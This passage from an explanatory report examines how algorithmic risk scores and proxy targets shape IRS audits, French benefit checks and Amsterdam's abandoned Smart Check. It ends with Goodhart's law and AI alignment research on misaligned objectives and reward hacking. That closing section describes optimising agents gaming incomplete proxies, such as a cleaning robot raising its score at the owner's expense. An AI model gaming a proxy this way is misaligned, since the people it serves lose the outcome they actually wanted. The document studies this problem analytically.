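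Black and colleagues also tried to make the classifier fairer without changing its target. Requiring it to detect the same share of underreporters at every income level cut the amount detected to $0.69 billion and still left too few audits at the highest incomes. A simpler rule that audit rates must not fall as income rises cost only about $50 million. Neither change came close to the gain from predicting amounts.

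These results depend on holding the number of audits fixed. The researchers also fixed the budget instead, at $125 million, roughly what they estimated the IRS spent on these audits each year. When they worked down each list until the money ran out, the ranking by amount found $2.2 billion and the ranking by probability found $3.7 billion. The ranking by amount found less because its audits of high earners used up the budget quickly. An audit in the top tenth of incomes could cost 41 times as much as the cheapest kind.

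Selecting the audits with the highest return per dollar of cost found about $19 billion to $21 billion, depending on the model, but nearly all of those audits fell on people with low incomes. The example shows why, because with $2,000 the IRS can audit one business owner and expect $8,000, or audit 80 people like the parent and expect $160,000. An agency that rationally pursues revenue can therefore concentrate its audits on the poor.

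However, those audits cost little partly because the IRS chose to audit people with low incomes by post and to treat silence as noncompliance. The cost estimates also leave out appeals and the taxpayer's own time and distress. If the IRS had to establish the facts when someone did not reply, auditing the parent would look less attractive.

### Estimating audit rates by race

The IRS does not ask taxpayers their race, so Elzayn and colleagues had to infer it to compare audit rates by race. They used about 148 million tax returns for 2014, the 780,627 ordinary audits that followed, and the random audits from 2010 to 2014.

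For each return, the researchers estimated the probability that the main filer was Black from the person's first name, surname and census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. The method starts with the share of the population that is Black, about 12.2%, which gives odds of 0.139 to 1. It then multiplies those odds by how many times more common each clue is among Black people than among others. If the first name is twice as common, the surname three times as common, and living in that block group four times as common, the odds become 0.139 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 3.34 to 1, a probability of about 77%. This multiplication assumes that the three clues are independent among people of the same race, which is probably untrue, since relatives share surnames and often live near one another.

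The researchers then calculated audit rates in two ways. In the first, they counted the person in the example as 77% of a Black taxpayer and 23% of a non-Black one. This method understates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with similar names and addresses. In the second, they fitted a straight line relating audit rates to the estimated probability of being Black, and took its values at 0% and 100%. This method overstates the gap if people with higher estimated probabilities face more audits for other reasons, such as living in poorer areas.

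To check which way the errors ran, they matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records in North Carolina, where most voters had stated their race. Both conditions held in the general population and among EITC claimants, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates:

| Taxpayers | Audit rate, Black | Audit rate, non-Black | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.24–1.71% | 0.36–0.43% | 0.81–1.34 |
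| EITC claimants | 2.99–3.73% | 0.85–1.04% | 1.95–2.89 |
| Everyone else | 0.40–0.47% | 0.29–0.30% | 0.10–0.18 |

The IRS therefore audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although its software did not use race. The researchers also measured the overall gap in audit rates directly, using self-reported race from voter records. It was 0.84 percentage points in the matched sample and 1.28 after they weighted the sample to resemble the country. Estimates based on addresses alone, and on other tax years, were similar. The exact ratio is uncertain, but errors in inferring race are very unlikely to have produced the gap.

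Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits claimants more often than other people. This explains only about a fifth of the racial gap in audit rates in the study's main breakdown. Over 70% came from the IRS auditing Black EITC claimants more often than other claimants. According to Time, Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims and faced 43% of EITC audits. Even among claimants who had underreported by similar amounts, the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often.

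### Overclaimed credits or all unpaid tax

Elzayn and colleagues suspected that the gap came from what the IRS was looking for. The Dependent Database is meant to find people who claim refundable credits they are not entitled to. But EITC claimants can also underpay by hiding income, and some people with high incomes hide so much that they appear to qualify for the credit.

The researchers trained one random forest to predict the dollar amount of overclaimed credits and another to predict all underreported tax. They also simulated an "oracle" for each objective, which ranked people by the amounts the random audits had found. Every rule selected 1.45% of EITC claimants, the same share the IRS audited. The audit rates by race use the first of the two estimation methods, and the dollar figures are annual.

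| Rule | Audit rate, Black | Audit rate, non-Black | Underreporting found | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits, 2014 | 2.99% | 1.04% | – | – |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $2.30 billion | $13 million |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $4.11 billion | $134 million |
| Oracle for credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $3.98 billion | $23 million |
| Oracle for total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $8.86 billion | $99 million |

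Changing the objective reversed the gap and raised the amount found by 79%. Of the returns chosen for predicted credit overclaims, 33% wrongly claimed a dependent and 31% underreported business income. When the target was total underreporting, 4% wrongly claimed a dependent and 84% underreported business income. Black claimants were more likely to have wrongly claimed a dependent (27%, compared with 16% of other claimants), while non-Black claimants were about four times as likely to be in the top 1% for underreported business income.

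The errors in claiming dependents may result more from family law and circumstances than from dishonesty. Marriage rates are lower among Black Americans, and the rules can prevent someone from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if he helps support the child.

Even an oracle with perfect knowledge of credit overclaims would have left a racial gap of 1.08 points among claimants, a little over half the actual gap of 1.95. That part comes from the objective and from differences in the errors people make. Better prediction could reduce the rest. For example, the father's Social Security number was missing from the birth records of children claimed by 54% of Black claimants with children, compared with 37% of others, so the IRS may find it harder to confirm that a Black father is related to his child. When the researchers removed six features strongly associated with race from their credit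 model, the gap shrank considerably and the model still found about as much underreporting.

Whether the model predicted the probability or the amount of underreporting mattered less here than in the study of income. Predicting probability instead of amount shifted audits towards Black claimants when the target was total underreporting, but away from them when the target was credit overclaims. This choice therefore does not explain the racial gap in EITC audits.

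The no-change rate would not have revealed the difference between the two objectives either. About 89% of the returns selected for predicted credit overclaims contained some underreporting, as did 90% of those selected for predicted total underreporting, but audits of the first group found $5,952 each on average and audits of the second found $10,164.

Selecting audits by total underreporting also produces a racial disparity. Using predicted underreporting, the IRS would audit non-Black claimants at nearly four times the rate of Black claimants, compared with 2.2 times under the oracle. Prediction errors must therefore cause some of the disparity, as they do under the existing system. But it's hard to defend the present focus as a way to catch more tax evasion, because selecting by total underreporting finds more.

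Selecting audits by total underreporting would cost about ten times as much as selecting them by credits. Finding the extra $1.81 billion would require $121 million in additional staff costs, or about $15 found per extra dollar spent. At the higher costs of the very thorough random audits, the figure was still about $6. The credit rule found $177 per dollar spent, compared with $31 for the total underreporting rule. An agency that maximises the total left after costs would choose total underreporting, but one that ranks tax returns by the amount found per dollar spent could easily stay with credits. In the short term, the IRS might also lack enough trained examiners and have to audit fewer EITC claimants.

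The dollar figures are less certain than the direction of the effect. They describe adjustments that auditors would recommend, not money the IRS would collect, and an ordinary mail audit might miss business income that a random audit uncovers. The simulations also assume that people would keep filing the same returns, but more people might falsely claim children if the IRS stopped checking those claims. The actual selection model is confidential, but the simulated credit rule produced a racial gap of 1.75 points, close to the real one, which suggests that the rule was a reasonable substitute.

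The high audit rate for EITC claimants dates from a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration accepted tougher enforcement to protect the credit's funding. Federal law requires agencies to measure improper payments, which keeps attention on the credit. That requirement does not set the number of ordinary audits, and Congress does not require the IRS to prioritise credit overclaims over other unpaid tax.

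### Changes at the IRS

In May 2023, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel told the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers might be audited disproportionately. That September, in another letter to the committee, the IRS (2023) promised to substantially reduce mail audits of the EITC and similar credits. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live. A year later, the Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) reported that the IRS had stopped taking a fixed number of these cases and now chose the most productive ones as returns came in.

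Fewer audits and better selection are separate remedies. If the IRS halved its EITC audits without changing how it selects them, the gap in audit rates between Black and other claimants would halve in percentage points, but Black claimants would still be about three times as likely to be audited.

The IRS cut EITC audits significantly in fiscal year 2024 and introduced a new scoring model, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. The IRS also planned two pilots. One, which began in August 2024, uses machine learning to select EITC claimants for mail audits of their business expenses, to test whether the IRS can look beyond credits while keeping costs down. The other is a machine-learning alternative to the Dependent Database that still looks for people ineligible for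 credits. The agency expected to start it in fiscal year 2025 and have results about a year later.

TIGTA criticised the IRS for not setting measurable goals for reducing the racial gap. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year and accepted GAO's recommendation on the no-change rate. It had also used audit revenue to judge a pilot of its new scoring model, so it was starting to measure the size of errors as well as their frequency.

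It is less clear whether the IRS can afford more complex audits. For 2024, it planned almost 2.5 times as many audits of people with incomes above $400,000 as it had started in an average year from 2019 to 2023. But by March 2025, Congress had reduced the extra money for enforcement to $3.8 billion, according to Fox Rothschild's *IRS Increased Audits of High Income Individuals During FY2024* (2025). The law firm doubted that the shift towards high earners would continue under the new administration.

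Earlier budget cuts had reduced those audits the most. Between 2010 and 2016 the overall audit rate fell by half, but the rate for people earning $1 million to $5 million fell from about 8% to 2.2%. From 2010 to 2019 the IRS lost 15% of the examiners who audit by mail and 25% to 40% of those who audit in person. If it loses experienced examiners again, it may return to cheap audits of people who claim tax credits, even if its new models correctly predict that the largest unpaid sums are elsewhere.

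## France and Amsterdam: risk scores trained on past cases

The French family benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), assigns a monthly risk score to every household it pays, which helps staff decide whom to check. Amsterdam tried a similar tool on new welfare applications in 2023 and then dropped it. CNAF replaced its model in January 2026, while still defending the old one in court.

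### How developers build a risk score

Developers start with files that officials have already checked. For each file, they record the target variable, such as whether the check found an overpayment, and features, which are facts the agency knew before the check, such as income or the ages of children. A model estimates how strongly each feature is associated with the target variable and uses these estimates to score unchecked files. The agency can then investigate every file that scores above a threshold, or rank the files and start with the highest scores.

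CNAF uses logistic regression, in which each feature has a coefficient. The software adds up the coefficients that apply to a household and converts the total, *z*, into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). In *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, the member of parliament Catherine Couturier gave the coefficients of an older version as ranging from −0.81 to +0.89. A coefficient of 0.89 multiplies the odds of the outcome by *e*⁰·⁸⁹, or about 2.4, which is called the odds ratio.

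### Selective labels

An agency knows the outcome only for people it has investigated, which is called the selective labels problem. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 recipients, each with 100 overpaid people. Officials have checked a random half of group A but only 100 people in group B, all of whom they had some reason to suspect.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid people | 100 | 100 |
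| People checked | 500 | 100 |
| Overpayments found | 50 | 30 |
| Apparent rate if unchecked files count as correct | 5% | 3% |
| Apparent rate among checked files only | 10% | 30% |

The true rate is 10% in both groups, but one way of preparing the data makes group A look riskier, and the other makes group B look three times as risky. The agency needs a random sample that includes people nobody suspects, since more files of the same kind would not help.

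CNAF checks 6,000 randomly chosen files every year, and it trained its new model on 12,000 such files from October 2021 to March 2023, according to its technical note on the model, *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026). The agency will also leave the model unchanged for several years, so the checks it prompts cannot feed back into the scores.

Only about 1% of the households in the sample, or roughly 120, had recently started or stopped self-employment, so the model's estimate for them is rough. Random selection does not guarantee that inspectors judge every household by the same standard, although France's Court of Auditors checks whether they follow the protocol.

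### What the French model predicts

The model predicts whether a household has an overpayment that totals at least €600 and has lasted at least six months. In the random sample, 18% of households had such an overpayment. CNAF kept this target from the previous version, which it built in 2018.

The target does not measure intent, so an honest mistake counts the same as fraud. In 2024 staff made 166,000 checks using the old model and classed 7% of them, or about 11,600, as fraud. The rest ended in an honest error or no error. The 166,000 checks were less than 1% of all CNAF's checks, most of which are automatic comparisons of records, but they made up 46% of on-site inspections, the most intrusive kind. They also led to 26% of the agency's fraud detections, even though the model does not predict fraud. CNAF's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026) gives the amount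 of fraud detected in 2025 as €508.8 million, up from €449.2 million.

The six-month minimum is meant to exclude errors that would have been resolved without intervention. The €600 minimum has not changed since 2018, although benefits have risen with inflation, so the target now covers somewhat smaller errors in real terms.

The target does not cover money that CNAF owes to recipients. The agency estimates that 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments, and concludes that its staff should concentrate on overpayments. That is a fair argument about where checks are most needed, but underpayments accounted for a quarter of the money that CNAF's checks corrected in 2024. A target that counted both overpayments and underpayments would be closer to the agency's stated aim of paying the right amount and, as in the American tax audits, would probably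 select different people.

### Why unstable income raises the score

CNAF left sex, address, nationality, previous checks and how often people contact the agency out of its risk scoring. It kept characteristics such as children's ages where the benefit rules could explain a link with overpayments. The model that covers the period before a recent reform has 17 features, and CNAF has published their odds ratios.

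Ms A and Ms B are hypothetical single people without children. Ms A moves between low-paid jobs and the revenu de solidarité active (RSA), France's minimum income benefit. Ms B has no earnings and receives RSA all year. Each figure below is a multiplier on the odds for a reference household that receives under €200 a month in benefits and has none of the other features.

| Feature | Ms A | Ms B |
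|---|---|---|
| Benefits averaging €200 to €1,400 a month | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| In-work benefit averaging €150 to €250 a month | 1.9 | 1 |
| RSA averaging under €545 (Ms A) or €545 to €560 (Ms B) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| At least two changes in RSA entitlement in two years | 1.3 | 1 |
| Answers a quarterly question about maintenance | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Income of 60% to 100% of the minimum wage | 1.1 | 1 |
| All features combined | 10.1 | 3.4 |

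If the reference household had a 5% chance of a large, lasting overpayment, Ms B's chance would be about 15% and Ms A's about 35%. Ms A's benefits depend on changing earnings that she has to report, and an error in one benefit can carry over into another. Some of the effect is arithmetical, because someone who receives very little can hardly be overpaid by €600.

The maintenance question shows how much the score depends on paperwork. The odds ratio is 1.9 whether a person declares that she receives maintenance or that she does not, so the question seems to identify people who have to file the quarterly declaration, whichever answer they give. People whose legal guardian manages their affairs have an odds ratio of only 0.3, which CNAF attributes to the help they get with their declarations. Both figures suggest that many overpayments come from difficult forms.

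France has started to simplify the forms. Since March 2025, CNAF has used data from employers and social security bodies to fill in the quarterly declarations for RSA and the in-work benefit nationwide. A second model, with 11 features, scores the months since the change, and the agency combines its score with the first model's until it stops using the first model in March 2027. In the second model, the combined multipliers are about 6.5 for Ms A and 1.8 for Ms B, so the ratio between them has risen slightly, from 2.9 to 3.6.

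The new model could also penalise people for correcting the government's data, which under Robodebt was the only way to avoid a false debt. If someone lowers the pre-filled income by more than €150 on average in at least two declarations, and a specialist unit has not checked the changes, the model multiplies their odds by 2.9. According to minutes of the agency's ethics committee (CNAF, 2025), such corrections are rare and usually wrong. But the training files date from before pre-filling, so CNAF had to estimate the effect from differences between declared income and payroll data. People who left out some wages in 2022 may differ from people who now see a wrong figure and change it.

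### The agency's defence and the court case

On 15 October 2024, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring, according to Amnesty International's *France* (2024). They are challenging CNAF's refusal to withdraw the system.

Their main evidence on discrimination is an October 2025 study by CNAF's own statistics department. It compared the 5% of households with the highest scores to all recipients in 2024, under both the old and the new model. According to the summary in La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a brief filed in January 2026, the study found that single parents (especially women), unemployed people, households with incomes up to the minimum wage and people from outside the European Union were over-represented in the top 5%. Nationality is not a feature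 of the new model, so other features must be acting as proxies for it.

CNAF told the court that the study was neither reliable nor significant, partly because staff do not simply check the highest scores. The claimants reply that score-based checks reached only about 1.9% of households in 2021, so nearly everyone checked would fall within the top 5%. One can reasonably infer the direction of the bias from this, but not its exact size.

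The claimants also argue that the model discriminates directly, because French law protects characteristics such as family situation and economic vulnerability, and the model raises scores for some of them. CNAF answers that it needs the same information to calculate benefits. The claimants are right that this answer is not enough, since using a child's age to calculate a payment is different from using it to choose whom to investigate. But the law allows different treatment that is necessary and appropriate for a legitimate aim, and CNAF says it has too few staff to work without targeting. It adds that the model selects fewer households with no income than a random draw would.

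A check that finds an overpayment early can spare the recipient a large debt, as with Britain's Carer's Allowance. For a household with no overpayment, a check brings only work and worry, unless it finds that CNAF owes the household money. Even among people who had reported self-employed income, one of the riskiest categories in CNAF's tables, 56% had no large, lasting overpayment. That share should be lower among households with several risk factors, but many people with no such overpayment will still face checks.

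CNAF's other defence is that a person decides whom to check. Staff receive a list in order of score, but they also use other information and plan their visits to save travel. European data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. The claimants cite a 2023 judgment in which the European Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision in itself. They argue that if CNAF's score strongly influences who faces a check, the restriction applies, and if it does not, CNAF has no need to calculate it. This argument is not quite conclusive, because a score could improve the choice of files on average without settling any particular case. Still, the November 2025 minutes of CNAF's ethics working group record a warning that a court could treat the process as automated if the score proved decisive (CNAF, 2025). The agency plans to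 track how many high-scoring files remain unchecked after several months, which should show how freely staff depart from the list.

CNAF published the new model's source code on 15 January 2026. Days later, ten more organisations joined the case, bringing the total to 25, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). The claimants had still not received the code of the 2018 model, and asked the court to strike down the system from January 2026 if it would not annul the original decision. Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026) reported that the claimants expected a public hearing in the spring. CNAF expects to move staff into score-based checks as pre-filling makes other checks unnecessary. From March 2026, however, it will wait at least 24 months before checking the same household again.

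### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Rotterdam gave Amsterdam a nearby example to avoid. Since 2017 it had used a model with 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills, to select welfare recipients for investigation, according to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023). Rotterdam later told the newsroom that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups (Lighthouse Reports, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*).

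Amsterdam's Slimme Check ("Smart Check") used only 15 data points. It screened new applications for social assistance so that staff could settle doubts before a debt built up. According to the City of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, the model marked each application as worth investigating or not, and an enforcement employee then checked the result.

Amsterdam's label, "worth investigating", is milder than an accusation of fraud and matches the decision staff have to make. But whether an application meets it is partly a matter of opinion, whereas the French target is a sum of money over a period. Because the city trained its model on historical data, the model was also exposed to selective labels and any bias in past investigations, as the Dutch childcare model was.

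Amsterdam consulted the Participatieraad, a citizens' council on work and income, about the model's design and use (Openresearch.amsterdam, *Slimme Check*, 2024). It also tested the model for bias. *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a post on the technology blog The Digital Speaker, reports that the model at first wrongly singled out migrants and men, and that the developers reweighted the data to correct this.

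From April to July 2023, the city tested the model on real applications, having promised to decide afterwards whether using it was better for residents. According to the Pulitzer Center, officials found that the system was still neither fair nor effective, and the city abandoned it. The Digital Speaker reports that the bias had reversed, with the model now unfairly selecting Dutch nationals and women.

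### How a corrected bias can return

Reweighting makes some training files count for more than others. Suppose officials had marked 400 of 1,000 foreign applicants as worth investigating, but only 200 of 1,000 Dutch applicants. The overall share is 30%, so developers might want 300 in each group. They can count each marked foreign file as 0.75 of a file and each marked Dutch file as 1.5, then adjust the unmarked files so that each group still adds up to 1,000. The weighted data then has no link between nationality and the label.

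This balance holds only for the data the developers used. Imagine that the reweighted model flags applicants who have either irregular bank deposits or a recent separation, and that nobody has both. In the pilot, deposits of this kind become half as common in each group, and separations one and a half times as common:

| Flagged because of deposits + separation | Foreign applicants | Dutch applicants |
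|---|---|---|
| Test data | 20% + 10% = 30% | 10% + 20% = 30% |
| Pilot | 10% + 15% = 25% | 5% + 30% = 35% |

Two opposite disparities happened to cancel out in the test data but no longer do in the pilot, although the model and its treatment of any individual have not changed.

A correction can also go too far even when the applicants stay the same. Suppose 20% of foreign applicants and 10% of Dutch applicants need investigating. If developers equalise the flag rates at 30%, the model must wrongly flag at least 10% of foreign applicants and at least 20% of Dutch ones. The same correction would be fair if the original difference were entirely due to past prejudice, but developers cannot tell whether it was without reliable outcomes for both groups. Chance may also have affected the Amsterdam results, since a four-month pilot produces limited numbers for each group.

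### Whether better data or a better target would be enough

Random checks removed selective labels as a source of bias in the French model, but the same groups are still over-represented at the top of the list, so selective labels cannot be the main reason. More likely, people with low and changing incomes really have more overpayments, because the rules place more demands on them. A more accurate model would still flag them. Amsterdam's developers, by contrast, were adjusting old data without knowing how much of the pattern in it was real. A random sample like CNAF's would have helped them find out, but would not necessarily have made the model effective.

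Neither case is a good test of whether a better target would help, since CNAF kept its old target and Amsterdam's pilot tried only one label. If CNAF also looked for large underpayments, it might still select many single parents and people with irregular work, but more of the checks would end with the agency paying them.

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, distinguish repairing a harmful system from abandoning it. They studied campaigns against 40 algorithms. The organisations responsible had abandoned 24 of them, mostly after putting them into use. The researchers chose well-documented cases, so this is not a typical rate of abandonment. Amsterdam could give up Smart Check after a pilot, before its welfare office depended on it. CNAF, by contrast, has relied on data mining for years and plans to use it more.

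CNAF intends to compare the new model with two simpler methods of selecting households: choosing them at random and choosing those that receive the most in benefits. If the second method finds nearly as many overpayments as the model, the case for using family circumstances in the score will be much weaker. Pre-filled declarations may help people like Ms A more than any change to the model, because they prevent some of the mistakes that the score was designed to find.

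## Why optimising a proxy produces systematic errors

Social scientists described the problems with targets decades before agencies could automate debt recovery. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr wrote about "the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B". For example, a department might reward managers for raising debts while hoping for correct payments. Economists study such situations as principal–agent problems. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the principal as someone who designs incentives for an agent whose actions the principal can observe only imperfectly. A minister is in much the same position with a benefits agency, because ministers see total figures but rarely individual case files.

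The British economist Charles Goodhart made his better-known remark the same year, about monetary policy. Central banks had begun to target whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily. These relationships then broke down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when policymakers try to use it for control. In a first-person account reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a throwaway line based on limited observation. He adds that authorities with a target often want to show they have met it, and may change their own behaviour to claim success. That fits debt recovery well, because a benefits agency decides for itself how many debts to raise, whereas a central bank cannot simply decree how much money the public holds.

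The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) suggests may have come before Goodhart's. According to Campbell, the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more it is subject to "corruption pressures" and the more it distorts what it was meant to monitor. In one of his examples, employment office staff who were judged by the number of cases they handled held quick interviews that did little good, while those judged by job placements concentrated on the people who were easiest to place.

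### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which often occur together. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal, *G*, but can act only on a measure, *M*. In the simplest case, *M* = *G* + random error, and the regulator selects cases with a high *M*. Since a high *M* can come from a high *G* or a large error, the selected cases contain more error than usual. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart, and it occurs with any inexact measure. When HMRC used travel records to select claimants with no recorded return, it also selected people who had returned without being recorded.

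In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds in one range of cases fails in another. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates this to the difference between interpolating within the data and extrapolating beyond it. The savings forecast for Robodebt's backlog was an extrapolation, because nobody had begun to review those cases.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the regulator's action breaks the link between the measure *M* and the goal *G*. For example, a teacher who raises students' grades changes the measure without teaching them more. In Michigan, software could issue a fraud finding whenever a worker failed to reply, so a rise in findings no longer meant that the agency had detected more fraud.

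The fourth mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, involves someone whose goals differ from the regulator's. It includes the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred them for the reward. The Dutch Benefits department also responded to its incentives when it moved staff from handling parents' objections to checks that would bring in the promised savings.

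The damage errors do depends partly on how they are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, *M* = *G* + error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, where very large errors are rare, only a weak form of Goodhart's law applies. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of *G*, then *G* can fall as *M* rises among the cases with the highest *M*, so pursuing the measure does active harm. The paper suggests that this could happen with almost any algorithm that changes a complex environment, including one that does not use machine learning.

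Suppose that 100 people have true overpayments of up to $1,000. For 95 of them, the agency's calculation is within $100 of the right amount. For the other five, an employer has given the wrong dates and the calculation adds $5,000. Anyone who checks a random sample will probably conclude that the debts are mostly about right. An agency that pursues the largest debts first will begin with the five that are badly wrong. (A debt cannot normally exceed the benefit paid, apart from penalties, so the mathematical result about unlimited errors does not strictly apply. A few large errors are enough to spoil the top of the list.)

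### A model of a programme that expands

The next example also uses invented figures. An agency has been reviewing its 20,000 riskiest cases, in which 80% of people owe money, $2,000 on average. It now plans to review the next 800,000 cases, in which 20% owe money, $500 on average. Each review costs $150. Everyone reviewed receives a debt notice, which does $1,000 of harm through lost income, time and distress if the person owes nothing.

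An analyst who has results only for the riskiest cases might assume that the others will be similar. The forecast is then 800,000 × 80% × $2,000 = $1.28 billion. The true figures are very different:

| | Riskiest 20,000 cases | Next 800,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| People who owe money | 16,000 | 160,000 |
| Money owed | $32 million | $80 million |
| Cost of reviews | $3 million | $120 million |
| Net value, ignoring harm | $29 million | −$40 million |
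| People wrongly charged | 4,000 | 640,000 |
| Harm to them | $4 million | $640 million |
| Net value | $25 million | −$680 million |

The forecast is 16 times the money owed because it overstates the share of people who owe something and the average amount they owe by a factor of four each. Textbook examples of extremal Goodhart usually involve applying a pattern seen in ordinary cases to extreme ones. This agency makes the same mistake in the other direction, applying a pattern it has seen only in extreme cases to ordinary ones.

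The agency might never find the mistake in its own accounts. If the 640,000 people who owe nothing receive debts averaging $1,875, the agency will raise $1.2 billion in false debts and $80 million in real ones, and the total will match the forecast exactly. A pilot that used the same faulty calculation would also seem to confirm the forecast.

Automation makes this worse by lowering the cost of a review. At $150 per review, reviewing people who might owe $500 pays for itself only if more than 30% of them owe it, or more than 77% once harm is counted. If software cuts the cost to $10, the required share falls to 2% if the agency ignores harm, but only to 67% if it counts harm. The expansion then appears to earn $72 million, but its net value after harm is still −$568 million. The cost of caseworkers had limited the agency to cases in which it was likely to be right, even if that was not why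 it employed them.

The model overstates the harm by assuming that nobody can get a wrong finding overturned. Yet even if all 640,000 people could do so without any trouble, the expansion at $150 a review would still lose $40 million. The model also overstates the benefit by counting each dollar recovered as a pure gain, although the recipient loses a dollar. It leaves out deterrence, which could make the programme worthwhile if the checks discouraged enough people from claiming money they were not entitled to, but the agency would need evidence of savings on that scale.

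### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

A count of debts is inaccurate, and it also omits things that people value, such as a prompt answer to an objection. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when such omissions become harmful. In their model, a human cares about *L* attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that includes only *J* of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so at some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

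The robot has no incentive to preserve attributes that its objective omits. If it settles into a final state, it will have reduced every omitted attribute to its lowest possible level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this may not be a bad outcome overall, since gains elsewhere could outweigh the losses.

They then prove that optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually becomes as costly as one likes under two conditions. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough, and changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or unacceptably bad. Diminishing returns can satisfy the latter condition. As an attribute increases, the value it adds for the resources it uses has to shrink towards zero. (The proof of this also assumes that each attribute contributes separately to the total value and to the use of resources, and that the resources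 needed for a bit more of any attribute never fall towards zero.)

A hypothetical agency has 100 staff, with *x* people finding overpayments and *y* answering objections. Its value to the public is √*x* + √*y*, so both tasks have diminishing returns, but its target covers only the overpayment work.

| Staff finding overpayments | Staff answering objections | Score on the target (√*x*) | Value to the public |
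|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The target works well at first because the agency had too few people looking for overpayments. Once staff are split evenly, each further transfer raises the score but lowers the value. The value falls no lower than 10 because the formula assigns zero rather than a negative value to ignoring every objection. The loss would be much larger if people lost their homes because their objections went unanswered, which is why the theorem needs a condition on how far an omitted attribute can fall.

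The robot in the model can optimise forever, but a real agency may have to stop when it runs out of staff, loses a court case or gets a new minister. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect harm when an agency keeps optimising an incomplete target, but it cannot be used to predict how much harm a particular scheme will do.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine remedies. If the robot can leave all the omitted attributes unchanged, any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. This is difficult in practice because someone has to know what those attributes are. The human can also revise the proxy at regular intervals. This helps under certain assumptions, mainly that the robot wastes nothing, that the proxy always includes what matters most at the time, and that the world does not change faster than the human can react. If the robot can waste resources without limit, the only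 guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. The assumption about speed is hard for a government department to meet. HMRC opened more than 5,000 Child Benefit enquiries in a single week after it realised that something was wrong.

### When a proxy is safe to pursue

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines whether improving a proxy score could ever make the true result worse. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trying to increase a numerical reward, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The paper calls a proxy hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders.

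Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the robot's score counts only the attic and the bedroom, raising the score never leaves the owner worse off, as long as the robot picks a definite set of rooms. If the score counts only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

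Even the safer proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Compare a robot that always cleans just the attic with one that cleans the attic and kitchen 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing:

| Policy | Average score, counting attic and bedroom | Average value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clean the attic and kitchen 90% of the time | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If every randomised policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when either the proxy or the true reward rates all policies equally. When the list of policies is finite and at least two of them lead to different behaviour, some useful but imperfect proxy is always unhackable.

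Whether a measure is safe therefore depends on what the agency can do. Suppose the agency in the earlier model can either do nothing or review its 20,000 riskiest cases. If it tries to maximise the number of debts, it will review them, which is the right choice and worth $25 million. If it then acquires software that can review all 820,000 cases, the same objective will lead it to review them all, which is worth −$655 million. Counting debts may do little harm while a caseworker must find evidence for each one, but become dangerous when software can raise debts without evidence.

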